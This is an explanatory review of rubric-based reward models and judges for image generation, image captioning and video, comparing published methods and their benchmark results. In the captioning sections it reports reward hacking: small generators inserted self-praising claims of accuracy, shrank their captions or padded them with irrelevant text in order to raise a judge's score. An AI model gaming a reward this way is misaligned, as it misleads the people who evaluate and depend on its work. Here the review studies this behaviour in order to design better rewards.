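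Next, the system collects pairs that the weighted rules still get wrong. In each round, Gemini examines 16 of them and writes new rules to cover what the current ones miss, and the regression runs again on the old and new rules together. The system drops any pair that has come up more than four times, since its label may be noise. After ten rounds, Kao and colleagues keep the set of rules that did best on separate validation pairs.

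The resulting weights show which qualities best predict people's choices. In a set learned from HPDv3, the heaviest rule, with a weight of 1.52, is for realistic, sophisticated lighting and colour. Three overlapping rules about including the requested objects have a combined weight of 0.62. Suppose image a scores 0.9 on the lighting rule and image b scores 0.5, but image a lacks a requested plate, so it scores 0.2 on the three object rules while image b scores 0.9. If the other rules make no difference, D = 1.52 × 0.4 − 0.62 × 0.7 = 0.17, and the regression predicts a 54 percent chance that people prefer image a.

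Another rule in the same set, with a weight of 0.76, favours "compositional impact and atmospheric depth over literal semantic accuracy" when an image looks much better. Object counts are among the details it explicitly allows to be wrong. The rule may well describe what people click on, but it is the wrong criterion for an illustrator who needs three apples, and predicting human choices more accurately would not fix that. It also seems hard for a judge to apply to one image at a time, because "better" requires a comparison.

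Some of the rules are very narrow. In a set learned from the Pick-a-Pic choices, the rule with the most weight concerns the materials of well-known objects, with the brushed steel of a DeLorean car as its example. To apply such rules to every prompt, Kao and colleagues tell the judge to answer "yes" whenever a rule mentions something that the prompt doesn't. Two apple paintings then both satisfy the DeLorean rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the same instruction can make rules against unwanted additions ineffective. For example, one learned set includes a rule against watermarks and garbled text. If the judge takes its instructions literally, a watermarked image passes this rule unless the prompt mentions watermarks or text.

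Kao and colleagues tested the rules on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of experts' choices. Qwen3-VL-8B ranked 26.5 percent of the pairs correctly when it gave each image a plain score, and 62.5 percent when it used the learned rules. Most of this difference comes from ties, which count as errors. If a tie counts as half right, the plain scores reach 58.0 percent, so the rules improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

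The selection of rules mattered as well as their wording. Unweighted rules from an earlier method, AutoRule, reached 59.1 percent with the same judge. Adding positive weights raised this to 60.1 percent, and further rounds with random pairs raised it to 60.3 percent. Using pairs that the rules got wrong instead of random ones gave 61.3 percent, and starting from more varied pairs gave the final 62.5 percent. But rules learned from 256 choices did worse than a model trained on a large collection when the test came from the same source as that collection. On HPDv3's test pairs, HPSv3 reached 74.0 percent and Qwen3-VL-8B with the learned rules reached 63.9 percent.

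The rules also worked as a training reward for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The model's score on the short prompts of TIIF, a benchmark for following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 71.6, compared with 68.8 after training on HPSv3. Thirty people chose the best of four images for each of 20 prompts. They picked the image from the generator trained on the rules 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. The method needs about 20 judge calls per image.

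### Criteria written for each comparison

UnifiedReward-Flex compares images under three fixed headings: match with the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. For video, the second heading covers quality in motion and the third covers camera work. Under each heading, the judge writes criteria for the case at hand, scores both outputs and names a winner, and then it names an overall winner. For a prompt about a child healing a wounded kirin, a creature from East Asian legend, it added the heading "Narrative & Interaction", so that an attractive picture of the two figures would not be enough if it didn't show the healing.

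In Wang and colleagues' published examples, the two outputs' scores for each criterion add up to ten, so they show which output is better but not whether either is good. One prompt asked for a portrait with a café in the background. Neither image clearly showed a café, and each got 5.

In the first of two training stages, a smaller *student* model learns to imitate evaluations written by a stronger *teacher* model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The teacher evaluates 45,000 pairs of images and 45,000 pairs of videos without seeing which output people preferred. Wang and colleagues describe no filter for cases in which GPT-5.2 picks the wrong winner, so the student may learn from some evaluations that are well argued but wrong.

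The second stage uses human choices for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two answers. The student evaluates the same pair twice. If only one evaluation picks the output people preferred, it counts as better. If both do, GPT-5.2 selects the one with better reasoning, and people check the selection. If neither does, the pair is discarded. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy was 67.5 percent after imitation alone. It rose to 68.4 percent with DPO on right and wrong choices, and to 69.2 percent when DPO also included the comparisons of reasoning.

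When UnifiedReward-Flex serves as a training reward, the fixed headings count for more than the added ones. The judge compares every pair of outputs for a prompt, and each output gets a win rate under each fixed heading as well as an overall win rate. GRPO turns these into advantages, which Wang and colleagues combine as follows:

A = 0.7 × A(average over the fixed headings) + 0.3 × A(overall)

An added heading, such as one for physics, may appear in one comparison and not in the next, so it can influence training only through the overall part, which makes up 30 percent of the reward. Training with this reward nevertheless raised the video generator Wan2.1's score for the amount of motion on the benchmark VBench from 58.6 to 70.8, while training with an older video reward model lowered it to 41.6.

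In a single response, RubricRM analyses the prompt, chooses three to five weighted criteria rather than using fixed headings, scores both images on each criterion and adds up the weighted scores.

Kan and colleagues give an example prompt for a flooded cranberry bog with red berries and geese flying in a V. In image B, the geese don't form a clear V and the bog is made up of strange stripes.

| Criterion | Weight | Image A | Image B |
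|---|---|---|---|
| Required content | 0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Realism and detail | 0.30 | 4 | 1 |
| Composition and aesthetics | 0.20 | 4 | 1 |
| Logical consistency | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | 4.00 | 1.10 |

The total for image B is 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 1.10, so image A wins. The instructions require each criterion to cover exactly one aspect, but the first one covers the bog, the berries and the geese. The model also deducts points from image B for the same fault, the stripes, under three of the four criteria. The score levels are less specific than the criteria, since the published instructions define 0 as "failed" and 4 as "excellent" for every criterion.

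RubricRM also learns in two stages. Its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the prompt, both images and the human choice, and writes a complete evaluation. Kan and colleagues discard evaluations with formal errors, such as weights that don't sum correctly, and those whose totals favour the image people rejected. The student, a version of the open model Qwen3.5, learns to imitate 16,835 evaluations that passed these checks, without seeing the human choice.

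In the second stage, the student practises scoring on another 15,000 pairs, using GRPO with the teacher's rubrics held fixed. Its reward depends on how well its scores match the teacher's:

R = w₁b₁φ₁ + … + wₙbₙφₙ, where b = 1 − |student's gap − teacher's gap| / 8

The gap is image A's score minus image B's on one criterion, and 8 is the largest possible difference between two gaps. The factor φ is 1 if the student and teacher favour the same image or both score a tie, 0.6 if only one of them scores a tie, and 0.1 if they favour different images.

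For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", the student picked the correct image but misjudged how well the two images depicted the theme. The teacher scored them 4 and 2, while the student scored them 2 and 3. That makes b = 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and φ = 0.1, so this criterion, with a weight of 0.3, added only about 0.02 to the total reward of 0.63. A reward based only on the final choice would have been the maximum, leaving the error uncorrected. But the reference scores come from Gemini rather than from people, so the student also learns to repeat any mistakes Gemini made about the images.

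### Accuracy on the same benchmark

All four systems have results on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which allows a rough comparison. The starting accuracy is the accuracy of the same model without the learned criteria, except for UnifiedReward-Flex, where it is the accuracy of its predecessor, which used a fixed checklist.

| System | Judge | Starting accuracy (%) | Accuracy with learned criteria (%) |
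|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.6 | 62.7 |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | Its own 8B model | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| RubricRM | Its own 9B model | 66.9 | 72.0 |

The choice of model matters more here than the method. Gemini 3.1 Pro without learned criteria beats every smaller judge that uses them. The two methods that prepare a shared list of criteria get almost the same result with Qwen3-VL-8B, although AutoRubric-T2I scores each image alone and Auto-Rubric as Reward compares images side by side.

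RubricRM scores 72.0 percent, above UnifiedReward-Flex at 69.2 percent but below its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Kan and colleagues measured at 74.4 percent. Tian and colleagues measured 75.1 percent for the same Gemini model, so such figures depend somewhat on the set-up. RubricRM's lead over UnifiedReward-Flex is modest for a test with 1,000 pairs, where each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. On GenAI-Bench, another collection of human choices, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points (74.1 against 73.4 percent). The two systems also start from different base models, so their designs may not explain the difference.

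Most of RubricRM's gain comes from imitating the teacher's rubrics. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 9B model's score rose from 66.9 to 70.3 percent after imitation and to 72.0 percent after reinforcement learning. The 4B model's score rose from 63.3 to 70.1 percent after imitation, but only to 70.5 percent after reinforcement learning. On GenAI-Bench, imitation added 9.6 points to the 9B model's score, and reinforcement learning added about one more.

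### Reasons or justifications

Except in UnifiedReward-Flex, the model that writes the criteria is told which image people preferred. It could therefore produce a justification unrelated to their reasons for choosing that image.

Suppose a prompt asks for three apples. Image A shows four apples with lovely brushwork, and image B shows three with duller brushwork. Image A deserves 0 for the number of apples and 4 for the brushwork, and image B deserves 4 and 2. With equal weights, A gets 2 and B gets 3. If people chose A, the teacher can give the brushwork a weight of 0.8, and A wins by 3.2 to 2.4. This evaluation would pass RubricRM's filter. The teacher could write the same rubric whether people chose A for its brushwork, didn't count the apples or clicked on the wrong image. Kan and colleagues found enough wrong labels in GenAI-Bench to build a cleaned version.

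Showing the teacher the label means that the quality of the training data doesn't depend on the teacher's own ability to pick the winner. This matters because Gemini 3.1 Pro picks a different winner from the experts on about a quarter of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. The teacher's biases can still affect which criteria it writes, but not which image wins. The teacher also still has to choose criteria, set weights and point to evidence in the images. Hiding the label and keeping only the evaluations that match it would lose many pairs, probably the difficult ones from which the student has most to learn.

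One of their experiments, which bears on the objection, trained the same models on the same pairs to predict only the winner, without any rubric. The 9B model trained this way scored 66.4 percent on Multimodal RewardBench 2, about the same as before training, while the one trained to imitate the rubrics scored 70.3 percent. On GenAI-Bench, the scores were 71.1 and 73.0 percent. The student never sees the label, so it must have learned something from the rubrics that helps with new pairs. But this could be the habit of examining images point by point, rather than the particular reasons in the rubrics. To find out, one could train a student on rubrics from a teacher that didn't know the winner, with everything else unchanged. The results for UnifiedReward-Flex can't answer this question, because it used a different teacher, base model and form of evaluation.

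Kan and colleagues also checked how much the reasons depend on the teacher. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons, half of them on image editing, with the human choices given. On average, two teachers' rubrics had at least one criterion in common in 91.5 percent of cases, and the average overlap was 0.53. Gemini and GPT agreed least, with no criterion in common in 16.5 percent of cases, even though both had been given the human choice.

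Kan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, since a rubric has only three or four criteria and different valid reasons can support the same choice. That is fair, but it also means we can't infer from a rubric why people chose an image. They compared only the rubrics and did not train a student with each teacher, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

AutoRubric-T2I has the best protection against invented reasons. Gemini 3 Flash is shown which image people preferred when it proposes a rule, but the judge applies the rule without that information, and the rule keeps its weight only if it helps predict choices across the 256 pairs. A reason invented to explain one pair will usually fail this test. A rule can still pass because it correlates with the real reason. If images with accurate hands also tend to have better lighting, a rule about lighting can gain weight from choices that people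 made because of the hands.

A trained judge's criteria may also not be the reason for its decision. RubricRM receives both images before it writes its criteria, so it could favour one from the start and choose weights that support it. Kan and colleagues warn that its criteria and scores are not "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision".

### Shared and prompt-specific rules

A rule that applies to all prompts can't specify three apples. The closest one in the published sets of Kao and colleagues requires an image to follow every instruction in the prompt, including numerical ones. To apply it, the judge has to find the number in the prompt, count the apples and check every other instruction, all in one answer. A criterion written for the prompt, such as "there are exactly three apples", already states the number and limits the judge to one check. Shared rules therefore avoid mistakes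 in writing criteria for a particular prompt, but they make the judge's task harder and give it more chances to get the verdict wrong.

Shared rules are easier to test and correct than criteria written for a single prompt. A developer can read 20 shared rules once, see how well each predicts hundreds of choices, and remove a bad one. A criterion used for only one prompt can't be tested this way. But the weights of shared rules reflect an average over many prompts. Kao and colleagues expect these weights to fit less well for unusual prompts, such as posters full of text, and suggest fitting them again on a small sample of such prompts or making them depend on the prompt.

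The RubricRM paper also criticizes prompt-specific checklists like RubricRL's for weighting all criteria equally and mainly covering what the prompt states. RubricRM sets its own weights and also covers qualities the prompt may not mention. Visual quality was the most common type of criterion in its teacher's rubrics, at 17.9 percent, ahead of the accuracy of the main subject at 14.9 percent.

Another problem is that prompt-specific criteria can change from one run to the next. Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five rubrics for each instruction in Multimodal RewardBench 2, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measured how similar the criteria were in meaning. For generated images, the similarity was 0.76 between rubrics for the same prompt, 0.60 between rubrics for different prompts of the same type, and 0.56 between rubrics for prompts of different types. The criteria therefore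 depend far more on the individual prompt than on its type.

The weights of matching criteria differed by 0.10 on average, which Kan and colleagues consider small. But each rubric has about four criteria, so a typical weight is only about 0.25, and a difference of 0.10 can change the winner in a close comparison. They did not measure how often this happened.

Criteria that change between comparisons are especially a problem in training, where the judge has to rank several images for the same prompt. Suppose it prefers image A to B for the brushwork, B to C for the number of apples, and C to A for the colours. Each image then wins one of its two comparisons, so all three get the same reward and the generator learns nothing. UnifiedReward-Flex reduces this risk by using the same three headings in every comparison, but the criteria under those headings can still change.

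## How are criteria found for describing an image?

The prompt "describe this image" contains no details to turn into criteria, so a person or a model must first work out what the image shows. A single reference caption is a weak basis for criteria because it may contain mistakes and always leaves things out.

### Criteria from five captions

Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, compare captions from several models to decide what a good one should contain. Five VLMs, the *teachers*, each describe the image: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Gemma 3 and two large Qwen models. The generator in training, a smaller Qwen model, describes it too. Gemini 2.5 Pro then acts as the rubric writer. It receives the image and all six captions, without the teachers' names, and works in three steps:

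1. It lists what the teachers agree on. A point counts as true only if at least three of the five make it.
2. It looks for points that the generator's caption omits or gets wrong.
3. It turns each gap into a pass/fail criterion with a weight. The weight is 3 for a critical failure, such as an invented object, 2 for an important one, such as a wrong attribute, and 1 for a minor one, such as a missing small detail.

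In one example, the image shows a cake with the words "24 CARROT CAKE", and a caption passes the criterion if it includes those words. The rubric writer must not write criteria for anything the generator already gets right, because nearly every new caption would pass them, and GRPO learns only from score differences between captions in the same group.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a caption passes:

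G = (w₁y₁ + … + wₘyₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the picture is the watercolour of four red apples on a blue plate, with a signature in the corner. The generator first writes "three red apples on a plate beside a window", although there is no window. The rubric and the verdicts on two later captions might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Caption A | Caption B |
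|---|---|---|---|
| Does not mention a window | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Gives the number of apples as four | 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Says that the plate is blue | 2 | Fail | Pass |
| Mentions the signature | 1 | Fail | Pass |
| Reward | | 0.625 | 0.375 |

Each caption passes two criteria, but caption A gets the higher reward because it corrects the more serious mistakes.

The rubric doesn't mention the colour of the apples, because the first caption got it right. If a later caption calls them green, no criterion penalises the error. To save money, Huang and colleagues write each rubric only once, before training, so it can't cover mistakes that first appear during training. The teachers' captions and the rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image, and rewriting the rubrics throughout training would cost far more.

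It may not matter much if rubrics become outdated during training. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, compared fixed rubrics with rubrics that a model rewrote during training based on a sample of the generator's current captions. The generator's captions beat an untrained model's in 68.4 percent of comparisons after training with fixed rubrics and 69.2 percent after training with rewritten ones.

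### A judge that can't see the image

The judge in RubiCap's training is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small text-only language model. It reads one criterion and one caption and answers 1 or 0, so the rubric has to supply all the visual evidence. If a criterion gives the wrong number of apples, the judge rewards captions that repeat the mistake. The judge's instructions also require it to fail captions that add invented details, but it can't identify those details without seeing the image.

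Huang and colleagues replaced this judge with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that can see the image. The generator's win rate over its untrained version was 68.4 percent with the large judge and 68.6 percent with the small one. Once a criterion states exactly what the caption should say, checking the caption against it is mostly a reading task. But the result doesn't show that the criteria were correct, because both judges used the same ones.

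Ji and colleagues give an example of a criterion that was too loose. An image showed car listings in four columns, but a caption described a grid with two. The criterion required the caption to mention a grid of cars but left out the number of columns, so the judge applied it correctly when it passed the caption. Ji and colleagues, however, attribute such failures to using different models to write the rubric and to judge.

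### Results of training with the rubrics

Huang and colleagues trained generators on 50,000 images from each of two datasets, PixMoCap and DenseFusion, and set aside 500 images from each for testing. For PixMoCap, people described the images aloud and a language model edited the transcripts. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the DenseFusion captions.

The main test was CapArena, in which a strong VLM, here GPT-4.1, picks the better of two captions for an image. The 7B generator trained with rubrics beat its untrained version in 70.8 percent of comparisons when the training data was PixMoCap and 64.4 percent when it was DenseFusion. On PixMoCap, training with an overall score from 0 to 10 instead gave a win rate of 67.2 percent when the judge was also given a reference caption, and 66.2 percent when it wasn't. At this model size, rubrics improved the win rate on PixMoCap by only 3.6 to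 4.6 points over a plain score.

The trained generator also beat PixMoCap's human captions 67.4 percent of the time. However, the untrained one already beat them 54 percent of the time, so GPT-4.1 may be biased toward captions written by models.

Another experiment used the same rubrics without reinforcement learning. The generator rewrote its captions to satisfy the rubrics and then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. The 7B model reached a win rate of 65.8 percent and the 3B model 64.0 percent, compared with 70.8 and 68.6 percent for RubiCap. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the information in the rubrics, and reinforcement learning adds about five points.

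Huang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time, using the 3B model and PixMoCap:

| Change | Win rate with the change (%) | Win rate of the full method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher instead of five | 58.2 | 67.6 |
| Three teachers instead of five | 65.2 | 67.6 |
| Four fixed criteria for every image | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Rubric writer doesn't see the generator's caption | 65.6 | 69.0 |
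| Equal weights | 64.0 | 66.4 |

The full method's result varied between 66.4 and 69.0 percent across these comparisons, so the 2.4-point benefit of the weights could be due to chance. The benefit of using several teachers is much larger. The test of fixed criteria is less informative than it looks, because none of those criteria required the caption to be accurate. They covered clarity, conciseness, coherence and the absence of self-praise.

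Expert annotators also compared captions in pairs without knowing their source. They preferred captions from the 7B RubiCap model to those from Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 61 percent of comparisons and to those from the 32B version in 70 percent, with ties counted as half a win. They found the 32B model's nested bullet points hard to read and noticed that it invented more details. They also found that the human captions in PixMoCap gave more precise object counts than the models' captions.

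Ji and colleagues, a separate team, reproduced RubiCap's basic result with newer models, getting an average win rate of 69.9 percent over Qwen3-VL-8B on five image collections. Their own method, which trains one model to write captions, write rubrics and judge, reached 72.8 percent. It gradually copies improvements from the version that writes captions into the version that writes rubrics and judges.

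### Captions that praised themselves

Training on an overall score worked for the 7B generator but failed for smaller ones. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was given the image, a reference caption and the new caption, and returned a single score covering accuracy, completeness and quality. The 3B generator learned to write much the same text for most test images, including the sentence "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." The judge rewarded this text, but the generator's win rate against its untrained version fell to 7.8 percent. The win rate for a 2B generator ended at 9.0 percent.

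Adding a claim of accuracy to a caption to raise its score is reward hacking. Overall scores don't always lead to it, since the same 3B generator reached 64.0 percent when the judge saw no reference caption. But a developer could hardly have predicted that adding a reference would make the result worse. A specific rubric prevents this trick, because a claim of accuracy doesn't satisfy a criterion such as "gives the number of apples as four".

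*CapRL* (Xing, Dong et al., 2025) reports two other ways in which overall scores failed. A version of UnifiedReward gave higher scores to short captions, probably because it was trained on the brief captions in text-to-image data. The generator's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". Another judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave higher scores to long captions, and the generator added passages unrelated to the image.

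### Questions that a caption should answer

Xing and colleagues instead reward a caption for being useful to a reader who can't see the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-72B looks at an image and writes multiple-choice questions about it, such as how many apples are on the plate. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then answers them from the caption alone. The reward is its accuracy over N attempts:

R = (r₁ + … + r_N) / N

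Each attempt uses a randomly chosen question, with its options shuffled because the model is biased towards some answer positions. The value of r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training a captioning model with question-answering data goes back at least to *CapWAP* (2020).

Each question works like a criterion with a known answer. The judge only tries to answer it from the caption, and a program compares its choice with the expected one, so the judge doesn't decide whether the caption satisfies the criterion. Self-praise in a caption doesn't help the judge answer the question.

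Xing and colleagues keep only the questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. This removes questions that a model can answer from general knowledge, such as the colour of a typical banana, and questions that are too hard for the 3B model, which they then train to write captions. The remaining questions are mostly about things the model can already identify when asked, so the training mainly teaches it to mention more of them.

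The filter left about 75,000 images. To test the trained generator, Xing and colleagues had another text-only model answer questions from 11 benchmarks using the generator's captions. Average accuracy rose from 39.9 to 48.3 percent, the same as with captions from the 72B model. This test closely resembles the training reward, so it may not reveal other faults in the captions.

In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images and five benchmarks, training with one question per image worked almost as well as training with three. Accuracy rose from 40.6 percent before training to 48.0 percent with one question and 48.5 percent with three. This makes sense because the generator isn't given the question. The question could be about the apples, the plate or the signature, so the generator does best by describing everything.

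### Lists instead of descriptions

Describing everything can make a caption worse for a human reader. CapRL's reward doesn't penalise irrelevant sentences, and an extra detail might answer a question. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) tested the released CapRL and RubiCap models, both trained from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, alongside its own. CaptionQA measures how many questions a text model can answer from the captions, while CapArena measures which captions a judge prefers. Higher is better on both, and CapArena scores can be negative.

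| Generator | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length compared with untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.0 | −34.0 | 1.0 |
| CapRL | 82.6 | −50.6 | 3.1 |
| RubiCap | 71.1 | −29.5 | 1.1 |
| BalCapRL | 75.0 | −3.8 | 1.3 |

CapRL's captions are three times as long as the untrained model's and answer many more questions, but the judge rates them lower. When Huang and colleagues compared the two methods directly, RubiCap's 3B model won 62 percent of comparisons on PixMoCap and 59 percent on DenseFusion. They noticed that CapRL's captions often ended with a claim to provide "a pure text model with sufficient information to answer any related questions". CapRL's reward prevents the empty self-praise described above, but it doesn't discourage adding a sentence of self-praise to a useful description.

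*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video and adds a reward for brevity. A caption gets the full reward up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and the reward falls to zero at 3,072. Captions of well over a thousand words can still get the full reward, so the rule prevents only extremely long ones. *CapRL++* also uses more than one model to write the questions, so that one model's habits have less influence on what the captions must cover.

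Ye and colleagues reward precision, recall and good writing separately. For precision, a language model splits the generated caption into single statements, and a VLM checks each one against the image. Recall is the share of statements in a reference caption that the generated caption covers. The precision check catches the invented cat that RubiCap's judge can't detect, because the VLM checks the caption's own statements instead of a list of expected facts. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also scores single claims, but in video captions.

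A statement counts towards precision only if it is also about something a person could point to in the image. Without this rule, the generator described three stone blocks mainly in terms of balance, harmony and tranquillity, and its CaptionQA score fell to 63.5, below the untrained model's. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may undervalue reasonable inferences that nobody can point to, such as that a scene is probably a birthday party.

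The writing reward keeps the captions from turning into lists. When Ye and colleagues removed it, average caption length rose from 203 to 375 and the CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0. The CaptionQA score rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at CaptionQA would have considered removing the reward an improvement.

RubiCap is less prone to listing, perhaps because its criteria cover only what several teachers mentioned and give more weight to serious errors. Its captions are hardly longer than before training. When Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words, their 7B model scored about 12 points higher on CaptionQA than it had before training, so it seems to have become better at choosing what to include. But neither method takes account of why someone wants the description, even though a blind person looking for the plate and an art dealer checking the signature need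 different captions of the same painting.

### A long caption that people have checked

In *PerceptionRubrics*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) use criteria to test captions from existing models rather than to train a generator. They selected 1,038 highly detailed images, including crowded scenes, documents, screenshots, charts and scientific diagrams. For each image, they first produced a long, accurate description, called the golden caption, and then derived the criteria from it. They did this because, they say, models miss fewer details when they write criteria from a full description than when they work directly from an image.

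GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8, a ByteDance model, each write a caption for the image. In up to two rounds, they compare the captions with the image, rank them and write improved versions. If the models don't all agree on one caption, Wei and colleagues discard the image. Otherwise, human annotators check and correct the caption. The finished captions average 770 words.

Gemini 3 Pro then writes two kinds of criteria, which people refine:

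- *Must-Right* criteria cover the essential facts. For natural scenes, the instructions call for general terms, such as "car" instead of "Tesla Model 3", and leave out most colours and materials. For screenshots, they require the exact text of important labels.
- *Easy-Wrong* criteria cover details that models often get wrong. Gemini finds these by comparing the golden caption with captions from a varied group of other models. If several of them invent an object, it writes a criterion that forbids mentioning that object.

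For a photograph of a vegetable display, one Must-Right criterion is that the caption mentions vegetables or fresh produce. Easy-Wrong criteria for the same photograph require the caption to identify the broccoli in the bottom-left corner and not to mention any people. There are 10,718 criteria in all, an average of 3.9 Must-Right and 6.4 Easy-Wrong per image.

The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, receives the caption and the criteria but not the image. The score uses a gate:

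S = G × (number of Easy-Wrong criteria passed / number of Easy-Wrong criteria)

G is 1 if the caption passes every Must-Right criterion and 0 otherwise. For an image with four Must-Right and six Easy-Wrong criteria, a caption that fails one Must-Right criterion but passes all the others scores 0, while a caption that passes all the Must-Right criteria and three of the Easy-Wrong ones scores 0.5. A plain average would reverse their order, giving them 0.9 and 0.7. Wei and colleagues chose this rule because a single wrong digit can make a description of a financial table useless. The Must-Right criteria for natural scenes are so general because a brief but correct caption would otherwise score 0 for leaving out a colour.

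Six of the 25 models in the test show how the gate affects the results (all figures are percentages):

| Model | Must-Right criteria passed | Images that pass the gate | Easy-Wrong criteria passed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 95.6 | 82.9 | 84.2 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93.6 | 78.9 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 78.2 | 69.5 | 55.2 |
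| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 32.3 | 35.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.0 | 26.2 | 30.5 | 8.4 |

Seed-2.0-Lite ranked first, and Qwen3.5-397B was the best downloadable model. Wei and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a "reliability gap", but a gap of about this size would arise even if a model's errors on separate facts were unrelated. Screenshots were among the hardest images for most models. Seed-2.0-Lite, for example, scored 79.2 percent on natural scenes but 59.1 percent on screenshots.

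Wei and colleagues compared the scores with Vision Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers about images. The two rankings were identical, and the correlation between the scores was 0.92. Two older caption benchmarks agreed with the votes much less. But the comparison included only five models, with scores ranging from 12.6 to 60.8. Models that far apart are much easier to rank than the four leading ones, which are within 1.3 points of each other.

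Long captions had little advantage. Length and score were unrelated for one of two models tested, and the correlation was only 0.17 for the other. But a caption fails a criterion if it omits the required detail, so a short, well-chosen summary will score badly. For example, "A car is parked" fails a criterion that requires a red car, even though the sentence is true.

### Mistakes that the teachers share

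Agreement between teacher models removes errors that only one of them makes. Suppose each of five teachers has a 20 percent chance of making a particular mistake about an image. If their mistakes are independent, at least three will make it only about 6 percent of the time. If they always make it together, this rises to 20 percent, and in those cases the rubric penalises the generator for describing the image correctly.

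RubiCap's teachers are not fully independent, since two are Qwen models and two, Gemini and Gemma, are Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes the rubrics, so it checks the consensus against the image with the same visual ability that produced one of the captions. Counting is probably a weak point, because the annotators found human captions more precise about counts than captions from the models, including the 72B model that serves as a teacher.

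The annotators for PerceptionRubrics found mistakes in captions that three leading models had agreed on. One caption described dust from a racing car's wheels as part of the bodywork. Another placed a pig outside its pen when the pig was standing in the doorway. The models tended to invent objects in dark or blurred areas. The annotators could correct these captions, but nobody checks the 50,000 rubrics for each RubiCap dataset in this way.

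Human checking doesn't remove every effect of relying on models. Wei and colleagues discard images on which the three models disagree, and these are probably some of the hardest. Gemini 3 Pro and Seed-1.8 also helped write the golden captions and were then tested themselves. This could favour them, although Seed-1.8 still scored only 54.3 percent.

Requiring consensus can also exclude true details. If only two of RubiCap's five teachers detect the signature on the watercolour, it doesn't count as established, and the generator gets no reward for mentioning it. Most models are likely to miss small or unusual details, so this training does little to make the generator better than its teachers at detecting them.

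## What do criteria for generated video have to cover?

A video can show everything the prompt asks for and still be wrong, because events happen in the wrong order or an object changes shape halfway through. Take the prompt "with the camera fixed, a hand takes one of three apples off a plate, and then a cat jumps onto the table". A checklist for an image would ask about the apples, the plate, the hand, the cat and the table. A video also needs criteria like these:

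| What video adds | Criterion for this prompt | Does the prompt state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | The cat jumps after the hand has taken the apple | Yes |
| Motion | The cat visibly jumps and moves naturally | Only that it jumps |
| Persistence of objects | The two remaining apples keep their shape and colour | No |
| Physical plausibility | The apple doesn't pass through the fingers | No |
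| Camera movement | The camera stays still | Yes |

The criteria that the prompt doesn't state have to come from general knowledge or from the video itself.

### What sampled frames can show

Judges usually receive a few still frames instead of the whole video. If they get k evenly spaced frames from a video that lasts L seconds, the interval between frames is Δ = L/k. An event shorter than Δ can fall between two frames. If it lasts d seconds and is equally likely to start at any moment, it appears in a frame with probability d/Δ. With eight frames from an eight-second video, a jump that takes 0.4 seconds has a 40 percent chance of appearing.

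*Caved or Convinced* (2026) gives the rule that frames establish the order of two events only if at least one frame falls within each. Events that leave a visible result are easier to order, because a frame between them can be enough. Suppose a hand takes one of three apples from a plate and a cat jumps onto the table. A frame with two apples and no cat shows that the hand came first, even if no frame caught the jump. But if one frame shows three apples and no cat, and the next shows two apples and a cat, both events happened in between and the frames don't show which came first.

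A good judge would then decline to answer. *EvOrderBench* (2026) asked models which of two actions came first, sometimes giving them frames that weren't enough to tell. In those cases, the best open models declined to answer at most 83 percent of the time, while three closed models each did so at least 90 percent of the time. Most open models named an order once they saw one or both actions. A judge that does this could pass the criterion about the cat without any evidence for it.

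Judges can also miss the order when the frames do show it. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), models consistently detected when noise replaced a frame, but in the main test they were generally near chance at detecting a swap of two consecutive frames. *GenVideoLens* (2026) tested two models on AI-generated videos and found that reordering the frames, or supplying all of them instead of eight, hardly changed the results.

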